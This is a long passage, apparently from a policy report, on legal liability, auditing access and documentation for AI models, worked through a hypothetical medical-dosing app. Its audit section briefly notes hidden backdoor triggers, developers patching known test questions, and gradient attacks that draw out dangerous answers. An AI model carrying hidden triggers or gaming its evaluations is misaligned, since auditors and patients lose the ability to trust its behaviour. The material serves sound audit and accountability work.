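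It is also unclear how to measure the market. The California court could use sales of DES for preventing miscarriage, but nobody has to buy a freely downloadable model. Download counts are a poor measure of use because one copy might sit unused on a laptop while another answers a million medical questions a day, and people can share copies without downloading them again. A developer that gave away a popular model could owe the largest share of the damages despite earning nothing from it.

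Dividing liability by market share would make more sense if several paid hosts ran identical weights and the patient could not tell which one had answered. The hosts would have billing records, and their products would carry much the same risk. But the hosts may have done nothing wrong, and the court in *Sindell* relied on the principle that careless companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost.

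The same judgment is relevant to whether missing evidence should count against the developer of an open model. The court distinguished the drowning case because the evidence about DES had disappeared mainly through the passage of time, not through the drug companies' carelessness. But it also held that the companies had contributed significantly to the lack of proof by selling a drug with such delayed effects. Someone injured by an open model could argue that the developer did likewise by publishing the weights.

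### Paying without a complete trace

Other schemes would require less of the victim. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from US rules on cleaning up polluted land, under which each contributor owes a share unless it proves otherwise. It also considers common funds like the one for vaccine injuries, which draws on a tax on every dose. In about 60% of that fund's awards, the government settles without finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay the hospitalised patient quickly, but nobody would have to explain the wrong dose. Free downloads also generate no sales to tax, so the money would have to come from hosts, deployers or the developers' other income.

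The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, takes the opposite approach and concentrates liability on the largest developers. A developer that released weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model, or by any model derived from it, within five years. If several such developers had contributed, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the developers would then divide it among themselves. The bill covers disasters such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage, so one wrong dose would not qualify. Victims would not have to separate a developer's mistakes from those of a later modifier, but they would still have to show which developer's weights were involved.

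## What auditors can establish with and without the weights

An investigator tracing a wrong dose starts after the patient is in hospital, but an auditor can look for the fault earlier and can also examine how carefully each company worked. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes an audit as a systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, often against criteria set in advance. What an audit can establish depends heavily on what the auditor gets to see.

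### The steps of an audit

An audit of the health app would begin with a question, such as how often the app recommends a dangerous dose. The auditor then needs a standard, perhaps no more than one dangerous dose per 1,000 questions, and some form of access, which could be an ordinary user account, the model's weights or the company's files. The auditor might ask the app a few thousand questions, have pharmacists check the answers, and compare the results with the standard to reach a finding. Somebody then has to act on the finding. The app company could remove the dosing feature, or a regulator could order it to.

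Cen and Alur treat the comparison with the standard as a statistical hypothesis test and liken the test's starting assumption to a legal presumption. Suppose the auditor asks 300 questions, picked at random from those that real users ask, and finds no dangerous dose. An app that fails once in 1,000 questions on average would still get through 300 without a failure about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰). An auditor who presumes that the app is safe would pass it, but one who presumes that it is unsafe and wants no more than a 5% risk of clearing such an app by luck would require about 3,000 questions without a failure. Whether the 300 clean answers are enough therefore depends on who has the burden of proof.

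### Who carries out the audit

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine. Commissioned auditors are outsiders the organisation hires, usually under a contract that sets the scope of the work. Independent auditors, such as regulators, journalists and charities, don't take the organisation's money. In the hiring case, the employer's own analysts could compare the rankings of men and women, or the employer could pay a firm to do it, as New York City requires every year for such tools. A journalist could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

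Internal analysts can see nearly everything, but their employer decides whether anyone else reads their findings. Journalists can publish freely but see only how the tool responds. A commissioned firm falls somewhere between the two, and its client can narrow the contract to exclude awkward questions.

### Testing from the outside

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on this access alone, mainly because a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour when a particular phrase appears. A random sample of 3,000 medical questions might also include only a handful about newborn babies, and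 a medical app could get all of those wrong and still have an excellent average score.

Black-box access also prevents auditors from examining the parts of a system separately. If the health app never gives a dangerous dose, the auditor cannot tell whether the model's answers are sound or a filter is catching the bad ones. Another company that used the same model without the filter might get very different results. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. In the hiring case, a tool might pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. Explanations of its rankings based on outputs alone are often unreliable.

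Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box access. They agree that it is not always sufficient, but argue that every auditor should have at least this much access and that it has advantages of its own. An answer the auditor gets by querying a system definitely came from that system, whereas a suspicious passage in the training data may never have affected any answer. The same test works on any model, however its developer built it, so a regulator can repeat it after each update. It is also fairly cheap, does not expose trade secrets, and lets the auditor test the app with imaginary patients before real ones use it.

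They concede that black-box tests cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice, and may not supply what an injured person needs for a legal claim. But they think auditors often do not need to see a developer's whole process for building its model, because an audit that has to work for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

Much of this disagreement goes away once it is clear what the audit is meant to find out. Black-box tests of the finished health app are the natural way to measure how often it gives dangerous doses, because they cover the model, the instructions, the drug database and the filters together, as a patient would encounter them. They are a poor way to rule out rare failures, and they provide almost no evidence about whether the developer was careless.

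### Testing from the inside

White-box access lets an auditor inspect and alter a model's weights and internal computations. One benefit is a better way to search for failures. For each part of an input, software can calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change there would affect the output. Instead of guessing at wordings, the auditor can use gradients to change a question step by step until the model gives a dangerous dose. Casper and colleagues find such attacks more efficient and more reliable for detecting unusual failures. If these attacks fail, the auditor can also be more confident in the model than if only guessed wordings had been tried.

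The auditor can also study how the model reaches its answers. In the hiring case, researchers could look for internal values that track an applicant's sex, change them, and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, that is evidence of bias that the tool's average scores might not show. They could also fine-tune a copy of the model to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed but did not remove. This matters especially if the developer plans to publish the weights, since other people will then be able to do the same. None of these methods fully explains a model's reasoning, so an auditor who finds no fault cannot rule one out.

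Grey-box access gives an auditor some of a model's internal information but not all of it. For example, the auditor might see the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. An app may give the right drug dose in a test even though the model put a 20% probability on a dangerous one. Without the probabilities, an auditor who asked the question only once would probably miss this.

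Developers of closed models worry that auditors might leak the weights. Casper and colleagues propose what they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors run whatever tests they like on the developer's computers but cannot copy the weights. They judge that this permits every white-box technique they compare except copying. They also suggest secure rooms and legal duties like those that already apply to auditors in other industries. A developer can therefore keep its model closed and still allow a thorough white-box audit.

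### Data, code and internal records

The weights are only part of the evidence. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, documentation, internal test results and details of how a company uses its model. With the training data, an auditor might find a faulty dosage table that led to a wrong answer. The auditor could also check whether the data contained the test questions, in which case a high score may reflect memorization rather than skill.

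Internal records can also show what a company knew. If its own testers had reported dangerous doses before launch, the company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. Such access is much less useful when it is limited to a short public summary, such as a model card, than when it includes the full files. Companies have resisted wider access. Casper and colleagues cite Google's 2021 lobbying over the EU's draft AI law, in which the company asserted that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

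| Access | What it can establish | What it can miss | Who has it with an open-weight model | Who has it with a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How often the finished app or tool fails on the questions tried | Rare failures, hidden triggers, causes | Anyone, for the model; users, for the app | Customers and users |
| White-box | Failures that guesswork would not find, suppressed abilities, some internal causes | Where the training data came from, how a deployer uses the model | Anyone, for the published version | The developer and auditors it admits |
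| Data, code and records | Sources of a fault, what a company knew and tested | How the system behaves on a new question, unless the auditor also tests it | Each company, for its own files | Each company, for its own files |

### What publishing the weights adds

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with the skill and computing power can run white-box tests on it without asking permission. The developer cannot limit the questions, edit the report or close the auditor's account. Other researchers can repeat the tests on an identical file, which may be impossible with a closed model that the developer has since replaced. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, considers repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise important, as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

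However, the weights don't allow anyone to recover the full training data or learn how a deployer uses the model. In the open dosage case, a researcher could download the original model, test it thoroughly and find that it handles doses well. The app could still be dangerous because of the modifier's medical dialogues or the app company's instruction to always give a dose. The modifier may not have published its copy, and the app company may keep its instructions secret. To audit the app, the researcher would need either permission from these companies or an ordinary account, which would allow only black-box tests.

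The weights also contain no record of how the developer tested the model. According to the *Updates* page of METR, an evaluation nonprofit, METR reviewed the methods of OpenAI's safety experiments on its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and made recommendations. Outsiders with only the downloaded weights could have run their own experiments, but could not have seen how OpenAI ran its.

Most outsiders can begin white-box tests only after the weights are public, when the developer can no longer recall them. Outsiders who find a serious fault at that point can warn deployers, but the best time to fix it has passed. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has at least as much reason as a closed developer to give auditors access before release.

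### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

The voluntary outside audits that Casper and colleagues knew of when they wrote their paper had involved black-box access and limited documentation. Anthropic, which develops closed models, has since gone considerably further. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company explains that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

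In November 2026 METR released the largest product of this arrangement so far, an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its method would also suit an audit of wrong doses, although the subject is very different. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

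The public cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to its opening notice, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to rely on METR's judgement of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

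Someone with legal powers could see more. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that the US Congress should subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. This would let a second reader disagree with METR while keeping commercial secrets from competitors.

METR has nonetheless used its access to internal records to reach findings that nobody could have reached by testing a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said its research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic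 risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review shows how an auditor can reject a company's evidence while accepting its conclusion. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how the model was used inside the company. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

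### How independent the auditors are

Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have expertise and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR took no payment for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time.

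METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it, and the November reports came out after Gyges wrote. The point about revocable access is harder to answer because it applies even if the auditors are honest. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to phrase its findings gently, and a company that dislikes the findings can invite a different evaluator.

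Other industries have rules to reduce this pressure. Cen and Alur note that the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms and search engines, stops a firm from auditing the same company for more than ten consecutive years. In the United States, a public board oversees the firms that audit company accounts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and could gain business from stricter rules about who may do them.

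### Protection for uninvited researchers

Some of the most useful auditors may be people whom no company would invite. A researcher who tries to make a closed model give dangerous doses sends much the same requests as someone who wants to misuse it, so the developer may suspend the researcher's account or allege a breach of its terms. Without a safe harbour, this gives the developer some power to choose its critics. A safe harbour could be a promise by the developer not to punish people who test its model in good faith, or a law that protects them, and either would reduce the risk to researchers.

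Cen and Alur point out that the Digital Services Act gives researchers special access to data and systems so they can look for problems regulators may not have considered. But that law concerns platforms, and most AI developers' training records fall outside it. In July 2026, METR set out what outside investigators should ask after an AI agent acts against people's intentions, what access they might need and how they should share the results. Its proposal does not oblige any company to give investigators access.

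Researchers who test a downloaded model don't risk having their accounts suspended. In the open dosage case, this protects someone who studies the original model but not someone who tests the health app, because the app company controls the accounts.

### Who has to act on the findings

In September 2026 six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to set up controls that monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary,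 though Trump called it morally binding.

In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

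This timetable sets the auditor's appointment a month before the deadline for the companies' own standards. A board committee can force a company to act, but its members answer to shareholders, and the patient in the dosage case cannot appeal to the committee. The accord also leaves out foreign developers such as Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its Kimi models.

The US government tests some models itself. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release. Outsiders therefore cannot know what a model had to do to pass.

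The EU has given the European Commission's AI Office much stronger powers as an auditor. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains that if the documents are insufficient, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, so it may be able to go beyond black-box tests. A developer that refuses risks a fine. If the office finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

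These powers let the office make someone act on a fault once it has been found, if the office has enough staff to use them. Before the powers took effect, Christoph wrote that the responsible unit was small and that there were even fewer qualified outside evaluators, and cited a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The powers also work better on closed models, because if the office orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer cannot switch off the app company's copy.

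## Documentation and incident reports

Auditors and courts investigating a wrong dose from a model rely heavily on the records each company made at the time. To decide who is responsible, they need to know who made each decision, what that person knew, what the company had tested, and what it told the next company in the chain. Suppose one of the developer's testers found that the model sometimes gave adult doses for children. A dated note of the finding would show that the developer knew, and a signed approval would identify the manager who released the model anyway. The document that came with the weights would show whether the modifier had been warned. If the modifier had been warned and went ahead without checking, it would bear much of the blame.

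### Kinds of record

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. The following year Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short description of a trained model and what it is fit for. They wanted developers to publish separate test results for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. A card for the model in the hiring case would therefore compare its rankings of women and men.

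System cards became common from about 2022, when Meta and OpenAI began describing models together with the safeguards and software around them. A system card usually covers only the developer's own service, so it would leave out the health app's drug database and instructions.

Component inventories come from software security. After hackers used a SolarWinds software update to get into US government networks, a presidential order in 2021 set out to make the government's suppliers list the components of their programs. An inventory for an AI product also lists models and datasets, with their versions. If a developer announces a fault in one version, a company can use its inventory to check quickly whether its product is affected. Incident reports are older than these other kinds of documentation, and aviation and medicine have relied on them for decades.

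| Record | Main contents | What it could show in the dosage case | Who would write it in the open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from, how people cleaned and labelled it, known gaps | Whether anyone checked the doses in the medical text | Developer for the original data, modifier for the medical dialogues |
| Model card | Intended uses, test results, known limits | Whether the next company had a warning about doses | Developer and modifier, each for its own version |
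| System card | The model with its instructions, filters and tools, and tests of the whole | Whether anyone tested the finished app | App company |
| Component inventory | Names and versions of models, datasets and software | Which model produced the dose | App company |
| Incident report | What happened, when, and how the company responded | Whether earlier users had complained | App company |

Nobel and colleagues separate fixed documents, such as model cards, from logs and other records of a system in use. An investigator needs both, because a model card doesn't include the patient's conversation. The records in the table don't normally include the name of the person who approved a release, which is usually in internal approvals, minutes or emails.

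### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much developers disclose about their general-purpose models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. One indicator is whether the company discloses incidents of misuse.

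Seven companies reported on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall partly reflects a harder index, since 55 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the team had made several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. Stanford University (2025) reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions,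 so high published test scores may partly reflect memorisation.

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight developers of closed ones in all three areas. Their overall scores average about 50 and 35. IBM accounts for much of the difference, and without it the open developers average about 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which make some of the most influential open models, average 30. Publishing the weights is also one of the 100 indicators, so open developers get that point for being open.

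A company's customers may affect its transparency more than its release policy does. Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to businesses were consistently more transparent. Both of the high-scoring open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. A business customer can ask for documentation before it signs a contract, whereas someone who downloads free weights has little bargaining power.

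The index doesn't cover modified models or the products that businesses build on them. In the open dosage case, the original model could have an excellent model card while the modified version has almost no documentation. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face by Weixin Liang and colleagues found that uploaders filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least consistently. An app company choosing a model for medical use would particularly need the limitations and evaluation results.

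Modified models seem to be documented less well. In 2025 Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg traced family relationships among 1.86 million models on the same site. They found that model cards tend to get shorter from parent to descendant and to contain more template and automatically generated text. A warning about children's doses on the original card could therefore disappear before the app company sees the modified model, even if nobody meant to hide it.

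### Records the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare a technical file on the model's design, training and test results, which regulators can demand. Developers must also explain the model's abilities and limits in documents for businesses that want to build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Many open-weight models are exempt from the first two requirements but not from the summary.

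In the closed dosage case, the app company would receive the documents for businesses and could hardly claim not to know about a limit they described. The patient would see only the public summary, which might list a medical website but would not show that one of its pages had a faulty table. In the open version, an exempt developer might give the modifier only a model card.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, comes closest to recording who decided what. It asks developers of the most powerful models to assign four responsibilities for systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) lists them as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, a board committee might oversee the process, while an executive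 owns a particular risk, a risk team helps track it, and internal auditors check the work. The developer must describe this division in its safety framework and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

A wrong dose is not a systemic risk, so the Code would not make anyone at the developer responsible for it. The app company could still adopt the same scheme by making one executive responsible for dosing errors and sending that person every complaint. An investigator would then know whom to question first.

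US states have concentrated on safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. As passed, SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger.

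New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. All developers of these models must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also register with the state and publish a safety framework. Chip Dispatch puts the fines at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

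Neither state would receive a report about the patient in the dosage case. New York's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The harm must also come from expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading control. Injuries below that threshold count if they result from loss of control of a model or theft of its weights. A model that gave a thousand patients the wrong dose would probably fall outside these rules. Industry-specific rules may cover such cases. For example, if the health app counted as a medical device in the United States, its manufacturer would generally have to report a serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration within 30 days.

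The state laws also depend on what developers can find out about incidents. The developer of a closed model may find an incident in its own logs, while the developer of an open-weight model may have to learn of it from the news. Weight theft, one kind of incident, cannot happen to an open-weight model because its weights are already public.

These definitions do not cover some incidents of the kind that worried lawmakers. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Ziosi and co-authors want California to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced further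 steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed successor to New York's law would require audits by state-licensed independent auditors.

New York exempts incident reports from its public records law. Companies may be more candid as a result, but patients, researchers and rival developers cannot learn from the reports. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which it says is no substitute for public information.

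Some companies publish incidents voluntarily. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) discusses an Anthropic report on threats the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system monitoring about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic writes these reports partly to help governments, security teams and other developers recognise similar threats. Companies can more easily publicise misuse they stopped than harmful answers from their own products, so voluntary reports are unlikely to give a balanced picture.

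### When records become evidence against their author

A company that looks for faults in its model and records them may be creating evidence against itself. Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits therefore discourage testing and disclosure. A test report can help a patient prove that the model caused the injury and that the developer knew of the danger. Proof that the developer knew can also lead to punitive damages, extra sums that US courts award to punish serious misconduct. Nobel and colleagues share this worry about what they call a "paper trail".

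An invented example shows when the incentive works against testing. Suppose an injured patient claims $1 million and has a 30% chance of winning if the developer never tested for the fault, but an 80% chance if a report shows that the developer knew. Testing raises the expected payment per injury from $300,000 to $800,000, even without punitive damages. If the developer then fixes the fault and prevents nine out of ten injuries, the expected payment drops to $80,000 for each injury that would otherwise have happened. If the fix prevents only half of them, the expected payment is $400,000, which is more than the $300,000 expected without testing. A self-interested developer therefore has most reason to avoid tests for faults it doubts it can fix.

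Strict liability would not solve this problem. Ramakrishnan points out that even if patients no longer had to prove carelessness, evidence of it could still lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He thinks the problem is especially bad in AI because manufacturers of other dangerous products test partly to satisfy regulators. The state laws on frontier models add some regulatory pressure to test, but only for catastrophes.

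The example assumes that a court gives the developer no credit for testing, but companies do use their records in their own defence. When the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, the company replied that GPT-4o had passed its mental health tests, and cited its published safety scorecard. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation protects responsible developers. It argues that voluntary standards, such as the risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST, can influence what courts regard as reasonable care. A developer that followed a standard and kept records could then show that it had been careful. The paper cites research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that comprehensive records can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability.

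This is encouraging, but nuclear operators are closely regulated, so the research doesn't establish that AI developers would benefit from records they could choose not to keep. The protection is also limited, because meeting a standard protects a developer only if the court considers the standard reasonable. In a 1932 precedent that Kierans and colleagues discuss, a US court found a tugboat's owner careless for not having a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer that never tested children's doses could be careless even if its competitors didn't test them either.

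Paperwork can also substitute for safety. Kierans and colleagues describe how safety problems persisted despite formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. A developer could similarly fill in every section of a model card without asking about children's doses.

Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks and empower independent parties to check that they do. A developer that has to run a test cannot protect itself by not looking. He also suggests extra damages when a developer has injured someone and did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident. In the example, an extra $2 million would raise the expected payment without testing from $300,000 to $900,000, making testing cheaper even if no fix existed. But the penalty applies only if the patient sues and wins, and Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes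 to liability would be enough without regulation.

Nobel and colleagues favour safe harbours for the transparency that auditors need. US law already has comparable protections. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, and a federal statute keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on plane crashes out of damages suits. A safe harbour for AI could encourage developers to report dangerous doses promptly, but a broad one would deprive the patient of the best evidence. A better rule would protect the report that a developer files with a regulator but leave its original test results open to the court. The EU's product liability rules encourage disclosure differently, through presumptions against a defendant that withholds evidence.

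The objection is weaker for warnings to other companies than for internal test reports, because a developer can benefit from giving a clear warning. Nobel and colleagues discuss a possible "duty to inquire" that would require businesses to consult model cards and similar documents, more carefully where the risks are greater. If the original model card warned against using the model for children's doses, the modifier and the app company would struggle to explain why they ignored it. Developers might respond by listing every conceivable failure, which would protect them in court, but an app company couldn't tell which warnings mattered. A useful warning would specify the test and the error rate.

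Courts have not yet settled when published documentation creates such a duty, and Nobel and colleagues note that a business may be unable to fulfil it if the training data or other important parts of the system remain secret. In the open-weight version, the modifier may also be a volunteer with no lawyer, insurance or testing budget. A demanding duty to document could lead that person to stop sharing models, whereas the app company earns money from the product and chose to use it for medicine. If the modifier's card contains no dosing tests, the app company can run its own or choose another model.

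## Negligence: when carelessness makes a party liable

Records of what each company knew and tested matter in court mainly because they can help a patient prove carelessness. Negligence is a tort, a civil wrong for which an injured person can claim compensation. To win, the patient in the dosage case must show that a company owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law, because courts have not settled whether a model is a product.

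### Duty

In the United States, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily must take reasonable care. The app company clearly owes this duty, since it invites patients to ask about medicines. A modifier that trains a model on medical dialogues and offers it for medical use owes it too. The developer has no dealings with the patient in either version of the case, but the duty to avoid causing physical injury does not depend on a contract.

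Judges can still rule that a whole category of defendants owes no duty, which ends such cases before they reach a jury. Ramakrishnan notes that car dealers do not have to check whether their customers have driving licences. Courts have also protected makers of non-defective components that other companies built into defective products, partly because those makers could hardly insure against every use of a part. An open-weight developer can make this argument more convincingly than a closed one, because it may not know that the app company exists, whereas a closed developer has a contract with that company and can ask what the app is for.

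Ramakrishnan imagines a university that obtains a developer's weights, carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases and gives a patient the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable, but doubts that any court would also make the developer pay unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness. This reasoning gives more protection to a developer that picks a reputable partner than to one that lets anyone download its weights, because some of the thousands of unknown people who modify them will almost certainly be careless.

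### Breach and the Hand formula

A company breaches its duty if it fails to take a precaution that a reasonably careful company would have taken. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand, who had also decided the case of the tugboat without a radio, expressed this idea in algebra. A barge had broken loose and sunk while nobody was aboard. Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of an accident, P, times the loss it would cause, L:

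B < P × L

The burden of a precaution includes money, delay and any benefits lost by taking it. The right-hand side should count only the harm that the precaution would prevent.

Suppose a developer could spend $300,000 before release on extra tests of a model's answers about medical doses. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault that only these tests would reveal in time, and each injury costs $500,000. The developer of a closed model would correct the fault after the first complaints, once it had injured two patients. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a correction, but many apps would keep running the old copy, and the fault would injure 20 patients.

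| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of the tests (B) | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Probability of the fault (P) | 10% | 10% |
| Loss if the fault reaches patients (L) | $1 million | $10 million |
| P × L | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Does the developer owe the tests? | No | Yes |

The answers would be the same if the tests caught only half of such faults, since they would then avert expected losses of $50,000 for the closed developer and $500,000 for the open one. A developer that cannot undo its release therefore has to take more care beforehand. The closed developer's figure is lower only if it watches for complaints and acts on them. If it ignored them, the fault could injure just as many patients as in the open version, and ignoring them would itself be a breach.

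The open-weight developer might also have a duty to release the model in stages. Suppose it first offered the model through its own service for a month, at a cost of $200,000, and discovered any remaining fault after two injuries. If there were a fault, the delay would spare 18 patients and avoid $9 million in losses. Even if earlier tests had reduced the chance of a fault to 5%, the delay would avoid an expected loss of $450,000, more than twice its cost.

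The formula can also justify publishing the weights. A developer would not have to keep them private permanently to avert an expected loss of $1 million if that would deprive researchers, hospitals and other users of benefits worth $5 million. Even if a court found it reasonable to publish the weights, it could still find the developer careless for not testing them first.

The app company has a cheaper precaution, a filter that blocks excessive doses. If the filter costs $20,000, a 10% chance of preventing one injury is enough to justify it. A modifier that advertises its model for medical use would struggle to defend skipping dosing tests, but a hobbyist who labels a copy as an untested experiment has a better excuse.

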